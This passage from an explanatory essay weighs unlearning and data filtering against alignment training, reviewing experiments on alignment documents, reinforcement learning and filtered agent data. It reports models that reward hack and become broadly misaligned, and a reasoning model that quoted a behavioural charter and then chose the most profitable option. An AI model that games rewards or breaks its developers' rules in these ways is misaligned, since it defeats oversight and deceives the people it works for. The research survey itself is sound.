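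On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On tasks the copies carried out as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may simply make alignment a more prominent subject for the model.

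The researchers did not test filtering. But adding good examples had a much larger effect than filtering in the smaller models, so if that effect fades under reasoning training, the effect of filtering may well fade too. AI Futures Project would also expect this, because it thinks problem-solving training will increasingly shape models' goals.

The ship experiments gave similar results. When Baines and colleagues replaced ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its choices, the charter documents had much less effect. In a different model from the one in the main test, that effect compared with a control shrank from 34% to 8%. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the most profitable option.

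The documents were also a poor substitute for examples. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. That is a real gain, but many people hoped such documents would cover the situations developers can't demonstrate, and a model that breaks an undemonstrated rule nearly half the time offers little assurance.

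Models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned, apparently because they associate cheating with being a bad AI. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to break this association before the models learned to cheat by adding training documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned once they learned to do it. Telling the models, as they learned to reward hack, that the behaviour was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment.

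Other experiments filter the data used after pretraining. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicted from a training set how it would change a model's behaviour, and used such predictions to decide which of 1,000 rows of ordinary chat data to drop. Compared with the alternatives, this added the least misalignment on three of the four models tested and tied for the least on the fourth. Dropping half the rows at random gave the worst result on three of the four, so the benefit didn't come from having less data. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, filtering reduced the added misalignment from 0.13 to 0.09, but the margins of error overlapped.

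In the experiments on agents mentioned above, the researchers had a model generate records of agents using tools, with instructions that led to some harmful actions, and then removed those actions. Models trained on the remaining records still became misaligned. According to *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, the tendency toward misalignment seems to spread through the whole dataset, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of the steps, though the experiments don't show which.

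If that is right, aims are a much worse target for filtering than virology is, because a tendency to misbehave, like rudeness, may have no particular documents to remove. People who want to change a model's aims would then do better to add good examples and get the rewards right. This supports the fourth premise for filtering aims, but it does not bear on whether filtering virology is worthwhile.

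### Who ranks unlearning low?

People mostly imply the ranking in the fourth premise through what they choose to work on. AI Futures Project comes closest to stating one. It says that if it were more worried about stories of bad AIs, it would put more effort into supporting Turner's research. It argues instead for alignment methods that reliably determine an AI's values, since a company that switches on a superintelligence while hoping its pretraining data was harmless has "already failed". But this ranks ways to shape an AI's aims, and it leaves open how much effort should go into keeping hazardous biology out of a model.

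Companies' published work doesn't contain a clear ranking either. Anthropic relies on classifiers in its products but has kept working on controlling what models know, and Wei thought the case for filtering might be different for misalignment. The OpenAI researchers who got negative results from midtraining are still interested in shaping a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning. Both companies have worked on using training text to make models safer, but their publications can't show what share of their safety budgets this work represents.

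According to *Announcing Geodesic Research*, the group behind the experiments on AI stories is moving away from full pretraining runs because adding text late in training can be enough and lets the group use larger, more capable models that others have already pretrained. Each of its pretraining runs had taken about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, or roughly $80,000 at the $4 hourly rate used earlier. Filtering needs a full run, so the change implies less work on filtering, although the group doesn't say that filtering is unimportant. Its seed funding came from the AGI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so at least one safety funder pays for work on models' tendencies, but this doesn't show that the fund considers removing hazardous knowledge less important.

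Unlearning does have a recognised place in technical AI safety research. Shallow Review, a map of the field, lists "Capability removal: unlearning" as a separate agenda, in the same category as using existing models to improve and align later ones. The map is an inventory, so being listed doesn't indicate priority.

The most direct evidence comes from *Expert Survey*, which asked 53 experts how important each of 105 areas of AI safety and security research is, and how readily work in it can make progress. The most promising areas included tests for specific dangerous capabilities, research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of agents. Unlearning is not among these examples, but that doesn't mean it scored badly. The tests for dangerous capabilities cover weapons, cyberattacks and deception, so the experts evidently think a model's capabilities matter as well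 as its goals.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth needs something more, because the size of a risk doesn't determine where extra effort does the most good. Suppose misalignment is ten times as great a risk as misuse, and that a year of one researcher's work would cut misalignment risk by 0.1% and misuse risk by 2% (again, invented figures). If misuse risk counts as 1 unit, the year of work removes:

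$$10\times 0.001=0.01\ \text{units of misalignment risk}$$

$$1\times 0.02=0.02\ \text{units of misuse risk}$$

Work on misuse would then do twice as much good. With a 0.5% cut in misalignment risk, work on misalignment would do two and a half times as much good as work on misuse. People who agree about which danger is greater can therefore disagree about what to work on if they expect different amounts of progress. The survey's separate questions about importance and tractability reflect this distinction.

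Some researchers don't think the field has to choose between aligning models and limiting what they can do. *Position* (2026) argues that controlling a model's capabilities should be a goal separate from aligning it. The paper recommends several layers of control, because each fails in its own way, and lists dual-use knowledge and models' ability to combine skills as unsolved problems. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a post by a researcher concerned with existential risk, makes a similar argument. It describes monitoring and alignment training as contests between pressures towards catastrophe and pressures away from it. It argues that if a model lacks a capability, neither a malicious user nor a misaligned AI can draw it out.
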